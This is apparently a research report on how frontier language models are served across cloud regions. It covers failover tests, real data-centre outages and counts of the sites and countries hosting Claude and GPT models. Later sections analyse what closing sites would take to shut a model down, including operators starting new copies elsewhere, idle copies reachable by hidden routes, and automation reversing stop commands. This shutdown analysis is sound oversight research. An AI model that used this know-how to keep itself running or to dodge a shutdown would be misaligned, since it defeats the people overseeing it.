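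Each message includes the conversation so far, but files, document collections and the results of unfinished jobs are harder to move. For example, when a customer gives Bedrock a large batch of requests to process in the background, Bedrock stores the results in the source region. An AI agent that depends on such files can't continue through another region or cloud unless the customer has copied them there.

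Rules about where data can go forbid some moves that are technically easy. A European bank may have to keep its customers' data inside the European Union, and a geographic profile enforces that by never sending requests elsewhere. If every European region in the profile were full, Bedrock would have to refuse the bank's request even if American regions had space. The bank could choose a global profile, but then it couldn't promise its regulator that the data stayed in Europe.

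### Tests of serving across regions

Researchers have built and tested several systems that spread a language model over distant regions. The tests use open-weight models much smaller than today's frontier models, so the exact gains may not carry over to Claude or GPT, but the designs still show what failover needs.

*SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of losing machines. It ran models on spot machines, which cloud companies rent at a large discount but can take back at short notice. Amazon gives at most about two minutes' warning, while starting a new copy of even a small model took 183 seconds. SkyServe therefore keeps more copies running than it needs and places them in different regions. If spot machines run out, it rents some machines at the regular price. It also checks regularly that each copy still works, and the user's software resends any request that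 a lost machine was handling.

In the main experiment, each copy ran Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model with 70 billion weights, on eight chips. SkyServe used two American regions and one in Germany, while the competing systems used a single American region. Between 0.34 and 0.62 percent of SkyServe's requests failed. When spot machines were scarce, an Amazon system that rented a fixed share of its machines at the regular price failed on 36 percent of requests. SkyServe cost 41 to 44 percent less than using only machines at the regular price.

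Geography doesn't explain all of that difference, because SkyServe could also add regular machines when it ran short of cheap spot machines. But Mao and colleagues have separate evidence that using several regions helps. In their records, spot machines in the same region tended to be lost at around the same time, while losses in different regions were almost unrelated. For one type of chip, widening the search from one zone, a subdivision of a region, to several regions raised availability from 29.9 to 95.8 percent. Their software can use several clouds, but the live test ran only on Amazon's, so the test is weaker evidence about switching between companies.

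SkyLB deals with uneven demand by sending requests to another region when all the local copies of a model are full. If one of its routers fails, the central controller reassigns that router's copies to the nearest working router. Xia and colleagues tested SkyLB on real chatbot conversations and math problems, using up to twelve copies of an 8-billion-weight model in the United States, Europe and Asia. It handled between 1.12 and 2.06 times as many requests as existing systems. In a test where American demand was three times as high as demand in each of the other regions, nine copies with shared traffic did about as much work as twelve that served only their own regions.

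That saving of a quarter comes from people in different time zones using the model at different hours. The same routing that lets one region cover for another lets the operator buy fewer chips, but an operator that takes the whole saving has less spare capacity when a site fails.

*Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes SageServe, a system that predicts demand an hour ahead and decides how many copies of each model to run in each region. Between forecasts, a router sends urgent requests to regions with free memory. The work used Microsoft traffic records, which the published abstract describes as coming from Office 365, with over 10 million requests per day. In a simulation of three American regions and four open models, SageServe used up to 25 percent fewer chip-hours than a method that only reacts to demand.

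Jaiswal and colleagues put the time to load a model onto new machines at about ten minutes if its weights are already in the region, and about two hours if they have to come from another region. The earlier estimate of 14 to 38 minutes assumed a network link with no other traffic, so two hours may be closer to normal practice, although an operator in a hurry could probably do better. Either way, failover works within seconds only if the other site is already running the model.

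Ling and colleagues tested KVCompass on 14 chips in the same three parts of the world. Each region keeps a small index of which machines hold which cached text, and the router uses this index, along with distance and queues, to choose a machine. The system handled 10 percent fewer requests when they stopped it from using caches in other regions, and 34 percent fewer when they made it ignore queues. After a failure, finding a site with free chips probably matters more than finding one that has the conversation cached.

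### How many sites can fail before users notice?

Whether the remaining sites have enough free chips is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model runs at N sites of equal size, a simplification that a later section drops. Each site uses a share u of its capacity, so the total demand would fill N × u sites completely. If k sites close, the other N − k can still serve everyone as long as

N − k ≥ N × u, or k ≤ N(1 − u).

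If ten sites are running at 80 percent of capacity, up to 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 can close before anyone has to be turned away. If five close, demand would still fill eight sites, so the remaining five can serve 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5 percent of it.

| Sites closed out of ten | Share of demand the rest can serve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0% |

Failover preserves availability, in the sense that somebody can still use the model, but capacity may fall a long way. With nine of the ten sites gone, the model still answers one request in eight. The operator can decide which customers get those answers, and a status page might describe the result as a severe slowdown. Someone who wanted to stop the model would still have one site to go. (Whether routing works this smoothly in real outages is the subject of the next section.)

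Data-location rules reduce the number of sites that can fail without customers being turned away. Suppose that six of the ten sites are American and four are European, and that neither group may serve the other's customers. At 80 percent load, the European group has spare capacity equal to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 sites, so it can't lose even one. The American group can lose one. If requests could cross the Atlantic, any two of the ten sites could fail.

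More sites can close if some of the work can wait. On one day in Microsoft's records, about 1.4 million requests needed a quick answer and 0.2 million, or one in eight, could wait for hours. If the requests that could wait also make up an eighth of the computing work, urgent requests in the ten-site example fill seven sites instead of eight, so three sites can close instead of two.

A developer can free up much more capacity by pausing its own work. Suppose any of the ten sites can run the model, and about a third of their work is serving customers, the same share as in Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026. Serving customers then takes 10 × 0.8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 sites, so the developer could lose seven of the ten and still serve all its customers if it stopped all its other work.

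## Did the models keep running when data centers failed?

The models mostly kept running, though users often couldn't reach them. None of the outages described here stopped a frontier model at every company that runs it, but several cut off most of one developer's users for hours. The amount of hardware that failed was a poor predictor of how many people lost access.

A local failure affects one place, such as a site that loses power or a region that drops off the network. A shared failure breaks something that many places depend on, such as the login system, internet address lookup, request routing or a software update. Failover protects against local failures but does little against shared ones, because the site that takes over has the same fault.

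### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). According to AWS updates copied by 404 Media, the fire department shut off both the power and the generators at one site, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline, so a customer with machines in all three was left with one working zone.

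The drone strikes also caused the longest disruption. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. BTW Media (2026) reports another disruption of the Bahrain region on 24 March, and Amazon was still giving updates on that region on 30 April.

None of these accounts reports that Claude, GPT or Gemini went down because of the strikes. This is weak evidence that failover worked, because none of them states how many copies of those models, if any, were running in the two regions.

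Claude went down the next day, about 23 hours after the fire began. According to status messages collected by IsDown (2026), the Claude website and its login system were failing while the API worked. Anthropic later found that some API functions were failing too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). GMT8 Press, a small news site, quotes the company as referring to "unprecedented demand". An overloaded login system fits these symptoms better than a data center fire in the Gulf does, although the status messages are too brief to be sure.

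### A region that dropped off the network

The best recent test of failover for a frontier model came on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that a cloud provider's maintenance system extended a routine job to too many network devices and removed the routes for traffic in and out of one region. Some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex got errors over a period of 6 hours and 42 minutes.

OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but it was almost certainly Microsoft. Petri's *Microsoft*, a news report on an outage in Azure's West US region in California, gives the same cause and the same starting minute. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) adds that work entirely inside the region continued. Any copies of GPT there probably still had power and held their weights, but no requests from outside could reach them. This was as bad for users as a data center shutting down, but it would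 have done very little for someone trying to stop the computation.

Failover worked that day, but slowly and partly by hand. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions 65 minutes after the errors started. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk traffic) started dropping OpenAI's traffic in additional regions, perhaps because the returning requests looked like an attack. Several regions shared these defenses, which turned a local failure into a wider one.

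A smaller failure four days earlier was similar. Cloud maintenance disabled one regional copy of a database behind OpenAI's identity service, and the remaining database capacity in that region couldn't handle the load. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that automatic failover moved some traffic but not enough. Engineers started rerouting requests manually after 38 minutes, and service returned to normal 19 minutes later.

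Anthropic also moved work to end an outage on 26 and 27 March 2026, when a slow network inside its infrastructure caused errors in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In an explanation copied in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), the company said it restored service by migrating the affected work to "healthy infrastructure", which could mean another cloud or other machines on the same campus.

### One building, most of ChatGPT

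An older case shows that losing one data center can take down a service that runs in many. On 26 December 2024, more than 90 percent of requests to ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of OpenAI's APIs failed because a cloud provider's data center lost power. ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. But OpenAI also reports that its text completions API kept working throughout.

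OpenAI could still run its models, but ChatGPT had lost critical supporting systems, including databases. OpenAI kept copies of those databases around the world, but the cloud provider had to do manual work to switch a whole region over to them. The two companies moved some of the databases, and ChatGPT recovered fully only when the provider repaired the region.

OpenAI promised to add a layer of its own software between its applications and the databases so that it could switch regions faster. Nineteen months later, in July 2026, its engineers were still rerouting traffic by hand. The later failures seem to have been milder, since OpenAI describes them as affecting "some users". After the July outages, it again listed better automatic rerouting among its planned improvements.

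### Northern Virginia, October 2025

The failure in Amazon's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 was local, but some of its effects spread beyond the region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. One program writes lists of addresses, and several others install them. One installer was running late and replaced a newer list with an old one. Another installer, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list while it was in use. This left DynamoDB with no address in the region, so programs couldn't find it.

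Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but the failures that followed extended the outage to about fourteen and a half hours. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones. An operator with copies of a model loaded on rented servers in Virginia could therefore have kept them running, but would have struggled to add more. AWS doesn't mention Bedrock in its report, so the effect on Claude there is unclear.

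Automatic failover made part of this outage worse. The system that checks the health of Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests over servers, began marking working machines as faulty. It repeatedly took them out of service and put them back when they passed the next check. Engineers fixed this by switching off automatic failover.

Problems also spread to other regions, which had power and working machines but depended on systems in Virginia. Some customers couldn't sign in to Amazon's management website from those regions, and some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries anywhere in the world because its software relied on a login function in Virginia.

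### Failures that every site shares

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with new code that the company had installed region by region. The faulty part stayed inactive until someone changed a policy two weeks later, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). The policy change spread worldwide, and the system that checks requests against customers' limits failed everywhere. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, says this left Google unable to authorize requests.

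BTW Media (2025) lists more than 50 affected services, including the Vertex AI platform. Every region but one recovered within about two hours. The last took three, according to the Google timeline in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), though BTW Media reports more than seven hours to full restoration. Until the regions recovered, moving a request from one Google region to another would have helped little. A customer with a gateway to another company's cloud had a better chance of keeping service. The failures were intermittent, however, and not every customer was affected. Pega's *GenAI GCP VertexAI Models* (2025), a notice to customers who use Google's models through Pega's software, reports no impact on the company's own services.

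A company that runs no copies of a model can also block access to it. Cloudflare relays traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a mistake in a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize bots. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that handles traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

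ChatGPT's website failed for many users for a little over three hours. Its phone apps and the API kept working, according to OpenAI (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that Claude had problems too.

Logins are a similar weak point. On 11 March 2026, a database slowed down after routine maintenance, and requests to the Claude website were slow or failed for nearly three hours. New sign-ins to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also failed, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) states that the API was unaffected. OpenAI had two short login failures on 21 July. People already signed in could carry on, and OpenAI (2026) says the models themselves were not directly affected.

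The software that spreads requests over healthy machines can itself cause an outage. In January 2026, mismatched settings caused Anthropic's load balancing to overload some servers, which disrupted Claude Opus 4.5 for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). On 14 July, a routing change at OpenAI sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and OpenAI reversed the change after about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

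### How one update reached every cluster

The widest of these failures came from a monitoring tool that OpenAI installed on 11 December 2024. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers that share control software, and the tool went onto all of them in 29 minutes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that every machine then began sending demanding queries to its cluster's control software, which collapsed in most of the large clusters. Services could still find each other through saved addresses for about twenty minutes, which hid the problem while the installation continued. All of OpenAI's services then failed or slowed down badly, and the last took 4 hours and 22 minutes to recover.

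OpenAI's engineers identified the cause almost at once, but they couldn't remove the tool because doing so required the control software it had overloaded. The first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover.

This outage showed that a single change can reach a developer's whole fleet in half an hour, and a deliberate stop command could presumably travel as fast. But wrecking the control system is a bad way to stop a model, since it can also lock out the people who would give the next command. The part of a cluster that runs the models can keep working largely without the control software, so many copies may have stayed loaded even though requests couldn't reach them.

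Automation can also undo engineers' fixes. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI engineers removed a faulty setting that had disrupted logins and other functions across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment restored the setting because a bug had kept the block meant to prevent this from working (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone shutting down a model would have to keep the same kind of automation from reversing the command.

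### Which kind stopped models more widely?

Shared failures interrupted the models, at least within one company's services. The table omits shorter incidents, and durations are measured to full recovery unless otherwise noted.

| Outage | Kind | Length | What failed | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Gulf, March 2026 | Local | Weeks | Two of three UAE zones; Bahrain region disrupted | No reported loss of a frontier model |
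| Azure West US, July 2026 | Local, then wider | 6 h 42 min for OpenAI | Some requests to ChatGPT, the API and Codex | Work inside the region |
| OpenAI's cloud provider, December 2024 | Local, but with vital databases | 7 h 40 min | Over 90% of ChatGPT requests | Text completions API |
| Amazon, Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Local, with effects elsewhere | 14 h 32 min | New servers; some logins in other regions | Servers already running |
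| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Shared | 3 to 7½ h | Requests to over 50 services, including Vertex AI | Some customers' services |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Shared | About 3 h for OpenAI | ChatGPT website | Phone apps and API |
| Anthropic database, March 2026 | Shared | 2 h 54 min | Claude website; new sign-ins | API |
| OpenAI update, December 2024 | Shared | 4 h 22 min | All OpenAI services | No OpenAI service fully escaped |

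Of the local failures in the table, only the power failure of December 2024 cut off most of a model's users, and it did so because of what was in the building. The most complete failure was also one of the shortest, when a wrong setting in OpenAI's global load balancer made every API request fail for four minutes on 4 December 2024, according to OpenAI's *API & ChatGPT Performance Degradation* (2024).

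But each of these shared systems usually belongs to one company, and its failures usually affect only that company's services. On 23 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had errors on the Claude website, the API, Claude Code and Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) doesn't list any service that Amazon or Google operates. In March, GPT-5.2 had problems in seven Azure regions at once for about 20 hours, but Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes this as a fault in Microsoft's own platform. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 was a mild exception, because it also affected Claude at Amazon and Google.

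After the December 2024 update, OpenAI planned to introduce changes in stages and to help its models run longer without the control software. Both measures would make an accidental shutdown less likely, but staging changes could also slow a deliberate shutdown if it had to go through the same process. OpenAI also planned emergency access to the control software, which would make a deliberate shutdown easier.

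### Outages that leave no record

Public reports probably make failover look less reliable than it is. AWS commits to publishing a detailed report only when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers, so if a data center fails and other sites take over smoothly, the failure may go unreported. In May 2026, for example, a cooling failure cut power to equipment in one Northern Virginia zone. IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026) gives the repair time as 26.5 hours. AWS told customers that it had shifted traffic away from the zone, according to The Stack. If that traffic included requests to Claude, the users who sent them may not have noticed the failure.

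The reports can also hide failures. OpenAI's availability figures combine all its models and types of customer, so a model could be down for one group while the overall figure stayed high. During Google's outage, its status page went down and the first notice appeared about an hour late, according to the Google report reprinted by Ventrata. Anthropic gave no cause for the errors of 23 February, so outsiders can't tell whether that failure was local or shared.

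No outage has closed most of a model's sites at once, so the effect of such a closure is untested. Local failures have taken out one region, or two in the Gulf, and the companies involved wanted to restore service as soon as possible. The strikes in the Gulf came closest to a forced closure, and Amazon responded by helping customers move to other regions.

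## How many sites and countries would have to be closed?

Amazon and Microsoft publish lists of the regions where customers can use each model. Together, the lists show 37 regions in 26 countries for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and 58 regions in 27 countries for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same year.

Those totals are not a reliable count of the sites that would have to close to stop either model. A listed region can simply pass requests to another region, and a region that runs the model may use several buildings. The two companies could run GPT-5.6 Sol in only 4 regions in 2 countries and still keep every promise they make about where they process requests.

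The number also depends on the goal. Stopping every copy of a model means closing every site that runs one, however small. Removing most of the capacity could take far fewer closures, because some sites are many times larger than others.

### Counting from the hosts' lists

AWS's customer page *Claude Opus 5* listed 33 commercial regions for the model on 3 November 2026, in 26 countries if Taiwan is counted as one. AWS also listed two GovCloud regions, which it keeps separate for US government work. Microsoft offers Claude Opus 5 on Azure's own hardware. A Microsoft list from March covers only older Claude models and has two regions, one in the eastern United States and one in Sweden. The count assumes that Opus 5 is offered in the same two.

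For GPT-5.6 Sol, AWS's *Regional availability by models* had 30 regions in 23 countries on 1 November. Microsoft announced the model for "all the existing 28 global regions" of its AI service. It didn't name them in that sentence, but a Microsoft list from June has exactly 28 regions, in 20 countries. Sixteen of those countries are also on Amazon's list, so the two hosts together cover

23 + 20 − 16 = 27 countries.

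| Model and host | Date of the list | Regions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Amazon | 3 November 2026 | 35, including 2 GovCloud | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5, Microsoft | March 2026, for older Claude models | 2 | 2 |
| **Claude Opus 5, both hosts** | | **37** | **26** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Amazon | 1 November 2026 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Microsoft | June 2026, before the model's release | 28 | 20 |
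| **GPT-5.6 Sol, both hosts** | | **58** | **27** |

AWS lists the regions for Claude on Bedrock in two tables, one for each internet address that programs can use to reach it, and the count includes each region only once. The count leaves out Claude Platform on AWS and the "hosted on Anthropic" route in Foundry, because neither company says where those requests run. It treats Amazon's and Microsoft's regions as separate even when they are in the same city. A count of buildings would have to correct for any building where both companies rent space.

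All 30 AWS regions listed for GPT-5.6 Sol are also listed for Claude Opus 5, so adding the two models' totals would count those regions twice. Closing one of them because of one model would probably interrupt the other.

The Claude total leaves out Google, which also runs Claude, so it is too low by at least Google's share. The totals also go out of date quickly. AWS introduced worldwide routing with Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025), and an old passage in AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* lists only five regions that could send such requests. Fourteen months later, 33 regions could send them for Claude Opus 5. Newer models don't always have more regions, though. AWS lists 31 regions in 24 countries for GPT-6 Astra, leaving out the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain,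 both of which it lists for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Regions that may only forward requests

Microsoft's June list contains good evidence that a listed region does not necessarily run the model. Customers could set up GPT-5.5 in Microsoft's Norwegian and Swiss regions under the European data zone, but Microsoft promises to process data zone requests inside a European Union member state, and Norway and Switzerland are not members. If Microsoft keeps its promise, data zone requests to those two regions must be processed elsewhere.

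Azure's Swedish listing for Claude has the same weakness. InfoQ (2026) reports that it gives customers a European address, but the computation may happen in the United States. In a footnote for the older Claude models, Microsoft states that the listed regions are where a customer's project must be located.

AWS gives more detail about Claude Opus 5, naming both the regions that may send a request and those that may process one. Of the 33 commercial regions on the list, 19 regions in 13 countries can process requests under a geographic profile or a promise to keep requests in one region. The other 14, including the two Gulf regions that drones hit in March, offer only worldwide routing, so being able to send a request from Bahrain is not evidence that a copy of Claude runs there.

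AWS's descriptions of global routing don't establish whether those 14 regions run the model. Its guide to inference profiles lists all commercial regions as possible destinations, but other AWS documentation limits them to "supported" regions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) says that global requests for GPT-5.6 go to any commercial region "where the model is available". If "available" means only that customers in a region can call the model, that could include regions with no copy of it.

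A minimum is easier to defend. AWS guarantees that some requests never leave the region where they enter, so each region with that guarantee must have at least one working copy of the model. For Claude Opus 5, five commercial regions and one GovCloud region have the guarantee. AWS also offers a profile that keeps requests within India, which needs at least one Indian region, and Microsoft's American data zone needs at least one region in the United States. The minimum is therefore eight regions in six countries.

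For GPT-5.6 Sol, AWS gives the one-region guarantee only in Northern Virginia and Ohio. Microsoft offers the model in its data zones, which in June were the United States and the European Union, so Microsoft needs at least one region in each.

| Model | Regions on the two hosts' lists | Fewest regions that fit the hosts' promises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 in 26 countries | 8 in 6 countries |
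| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 in 27 countries | 4 in 2 countries |

Both minimums are almost certainly too low, because chips are scarce and Amazon and Microsoft have good reason to use suitable ones wherever they have them. But the gap between the columns is large enough that a claim like "runs in 27 countries" should be checked before it goes into a plan.

The number of regions and countries can depend on the product, even for one model at one host. In Microsoft's June list, GPT-5.5 was available for ordinary global use in six regions in three countries, and for data zone use in 16 regions in ten countries. GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, was available for global use in all 28 regions.

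A customer could narrow the range by sending many global requests at different hours and checking the activity log to see where they ran. This would still miss regions that Amazon uses only when others are full.

### Buildings, accounts and unpublished sites

Moving from regions to buildings pushes the count up again. Amazon's UAE region, for instance, has three zones. If all 35 AWS regions on the list for Claude Opus 5 had three zones, and Amazon ran the model in every zone, there would be

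35 × 3 = 105 zones

to close, some of them with more than one building. AWS doesn't say in its region lists which zones run Claude, and it may well use only one or two per region.

AWS's *Data protection* says there is a separate Model Deployment Account for each model provider in each region where Bedrock is available. After Anthropic delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of Anthropic's software in those accounts. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and runs the accounts, and Anthropic has no access to them. This is stronger evidence that Amazon is the operator on Bedrock than the contracts and announcements provide.

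Losing the account in one region shouldn't affect the others, since each has its own copy of the software. If Anthropic deleted its own files, Amazon's copies would remain. But a particular model may not run in every region with an account. By AWS's description, Anthropic has an account in every Bedrock region, including any that only forward requests for Claude Opus 5. AWS doesn't say whether it keeps the weights of every model in every account, or only where it has chips to run them.

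Some sites don't appear on the lists of regions offered to customers. For example, customers can't choose to run Claude at SpaceX's Colossus campus. The developers name some of these sites when they announce contracts, but they don't publish a full list of where each model runs. There are also private and government installations, which outsiders can't count.

Claude Opus 5 therefore probably runs in a few dozen regions, in between 6 and 30 countries, and in an unknown number of buildings. The figure of 30 is a guess that allows for a few more countries from Google.

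### How unevenly is the capacity spread?

AWS and Microsoft list whether a model is available in each region. A region with a few servers is marked the same way as one with a hundred thousand chips, so counting regions doesn't show how much of the model's capacity would be lost if one closed.

The way AWS routes requests may indicate which regions hold most of the capacity for Claude on Bedrock. Under the American profile for Claude Opus 5, requests can enter through six regions in the United States and Canada, but only Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon accept requests from all of the others. Northern California and the two Canadian regions can process only requests that enter there. The European profile has six regions that share work and two, London and Zurich, that process only their own requests. Including Australia and India, 13 regions in 9 countries take requests from elsewhere. A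 host would naturally send shared work to the regions where it has the most chips, so these 13 may hold most of the capacity. Legal boundaries could also explain the pattern, since London and Zurich are outside the European Union, and two of the three regions in the American profile that process only their own requests are in Canada.

A single site can be very large, such as the one in the first Colossus deal, which had 220,000 chips. Losing a region with a few hundred chips would matter far less.

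But a site's size is a poor measure of how many users it serves. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to other work, so the largest campus could be serving very few customers on a given day. Anthropic could load Claude onto most of its capacity, however, so if someone might resist the shutdown, it is better to count all the capacity that could run Claude. Counting only the capacity now serving users is better if the aim is just to cut off the public.

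Past outages don't reveal the shares either, because Amazon's Gulf regions may have held very little of the capacity, or they may have held more and other regions took over.

### An invented network of 44 sites

Suppose a model runs at 4 sites of 200 megawatts, 10 sites of 40 megawatts and 30 sites of 5 megawatts. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the whole of each site can run the model. The total is

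4 × 200 + 10 × 40 + 30 × 5 = 800 + 400 + 150 = 1,350 megawatts.

Suppose also that one copy needs 150 kilowatts, including cooling. That would power roughly 110 chips at the Colossus deal's rate of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older chips, so the assumption allows for a considerably larger model. The network could then run 1,350,000 ÷ 150 = 9,000 copies.

| Sites closed, largest first | Megawatts left | Capacity removed | Copies the rest can run |
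|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,350 | 0% | 9,000 |
| 4 | 550 | 59% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 150 | 89% | About 1,000 |
| 24 | 100 | 93% | About 670 |
| 34 | 50 | 96% | About 330 |
| 43 | 5 | 99.6% | 33 |
| 44 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Closing four of the 44 sites would remove more than half of the capacity, because each holds almost 15 percent of the total. Thirty of the other sites are 5-megawatt sites that each hold less than 0.4 percent and together account for the last 11 percent. These would probably be the hardest to close, because a 5-megawatt site is much easier to overlook than a campus with its own substation.

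The 30 small sites left after 14 closures could run a thousand copies, and many copies would remain under other assumptions about power. The sites could run 150 if each copy needed a full megawatt, and more than 3,000 if each needed only the 32 chips of Hyperstack's test, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

Because the sites differ in size, the number that can close before users notice depends on which ones close as well as on spare capacity. At 80 percent load, the network has 270 megawatts to spare, which is exactly what all 30 small sites and 3 of the medium ones use. A government that began with the small sites could therefore close 33 of the 44 sites, or three-quarters, without the operator having to turn anyone away. Closing just 2 of the large sites would leave the network short of capacity.

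Capacity can be uneven across countries too. Suppose that the four large sites are all in one country, the ten medium ones are spread over five others, and the thirty small ones are spread over twenty more. One country then has 59 percent of the capacity and six countries have 89 percent, but all 26 would have to act to shut down every copy. Which governments could order closures abroad is a separate legal question. If real capacity is distributed anything like this, the country totals for Claude and GPT overstate how many governments would have to act to weaken a model severely, but may be about right for shutting it down completely.

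### Threats that need many copies and threats that need a few

Consider a group that uses the model to break into thousands of companies through a newly discovered software flaw. It has to reach as many of them as it can before they repair the flaw, so it needs a great many fast copies. Suppose the campaign would take 10 days with all 9,000 copies. If the work divides evenly among copies, then

10 × 1,350 ÷ 550 ≈ 25 days after the 4 largest sites close, and

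10 × 1,350 ÷ 150 = 90 days after 14 close.

If the companies need a month to repair the flaw, closing four sites isn't enough, but closing 14 gives them plenty of time. The thousand copies that remain would do some damage, but far less than the full network could have. Against a threat like this, it makes sense to begin with the largest sites and accept that some small ones will keep running for a while.

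That calculation assumes that the campaign needed the whole network. A campaign that had been using 5 percent of it would need only 450 copies, which would all fit on the 30 small sites. Whoever controlled those sites could turn away ordinary customers and continue the campaign at full speed. Removing 89 percent of a model's capacity therefore limits a campaign only if it was using more than the remaining 11 percent, or if the remaining sites' operators refuse to serve it. The operators' refusal may matter more in practice.

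Other threats need very little capacity. One copy could help a person plan a single attack, or work for weeks inside one company's network. Each copy also serves many requests at once. If each could handle 20 tasks at a time, which is again only an assumption, the 33 copies on the last 5-megawatt site could handle 660. Closing 43 of the 44 sites may therefore do almost nothing to stop this kind of threat, and all 44 would have to be closed.

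The list of 44 sites may grow, because an operator that wanted to keep the model running could start new copies elsewhere, perhaps within a couple of hours if suitable chips were ready. If authorities closed one site a day, the operator would have more than six weeks to look for new ones. Closing the 30 small sites at the same time would be harder to organize, but it would leave the operator much less time to add sites.

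## Who can switch a model off everywhere at once?

The developer comes closest, at least for a closed model such as Claude. The model may run at many sites, but they depend on a much smaller number of controls, most of which staff can use from an office. In June 2026, less than five hours after the US government sent Anthropic a letter, Anthropic's newest model had stopped answering requests on the Claude API, and Amazon had announced that it was revoking access in every region. But Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access, and the companies only cut off customers. They didn't delete the weights, and the model was back within three weeks.

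### Four points of control

A customer's request to Claude needs permission to use the model, an entry for the model in the service's catalog, a route to a working copy, and the copy itself. Removing any one of these blocks the request, but removing one of the first three leaves the copy running.

The service first checks the customer's account. Anthropic controls this check on its own service, and Amazon controls it on Bedrock. Large customers can also control access within their own organizations. Businesses that use Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, get Claude Fable 5 only if an administrator turns it on, according to GitHub (2026). The administrator's choice applies to one company, whereas Anthropic can refuse everyone who comes through its own service.

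A service's catalog is the list of models it offers. If the host removes a model, any request for it returns an error, even if thousands of copies are still running. Amazon keeps a separate Bedrock catalog for each region. Companies that resell access also keep catalogs, but when GitHub removes a model from Copilot, the model stays available everywhere else it is sold.

Routing determines which copy of a model answers a request. Amazon controls routing on Bedrock through its inference profiles, and Anthropic controls it on its own service. Anthropic can also send a request to a different model. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An operator could divert all of a model's traffic in the same way and leave its copies idle.

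An idle copy still holds the weights and can resume work as soon as the operator reverses the change. The developer's own staff and agents may also be able to reach it by a route customers don't see. To stop the computation, the operator has to shut down the inference software running every copy. The operator is Amazon on Bedrock and, according to Microsoft, Anthropic on Azure hardware.

| Control | Anthropic's own service | Claude on Bedrock | Claude on Azure hardware |
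|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Anthropic | Amazon | Microsoft for the account, Anthropic for the model |
| Catalog | Anthropic | Amazon | Probably Microsoft |
| Routing | Anthropic | Amazon | Not stated |
| Running copies | Anthropic | Amazon | Anthropic |

Google probably has much the same control over the version of Claude it manages as Amazon has over Claude on Bedrock. Each host can remove Claude from its own service without anyone's help, but not from a rival's. Anthropic is the only company with a relationship to all the hosts, but it needs Amazon to remove the copies on Bedrock, whether Amazon does so because of a contract, the law or goodwill.

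### How companies retire old models

Companies routinely use the catalog control to retire models that newer ones have replaced. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list several examples. On 1 June, Google discontinued Gemini 2.0 Flash, even for customers who had reserved capacity for it. On 8 July, it announced that it would stop serving xAI's Grok 4.1 on 20 August and that later requests would return an error. Later in July, it gave three months' notice that it would retire sixteen open models, including ones from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

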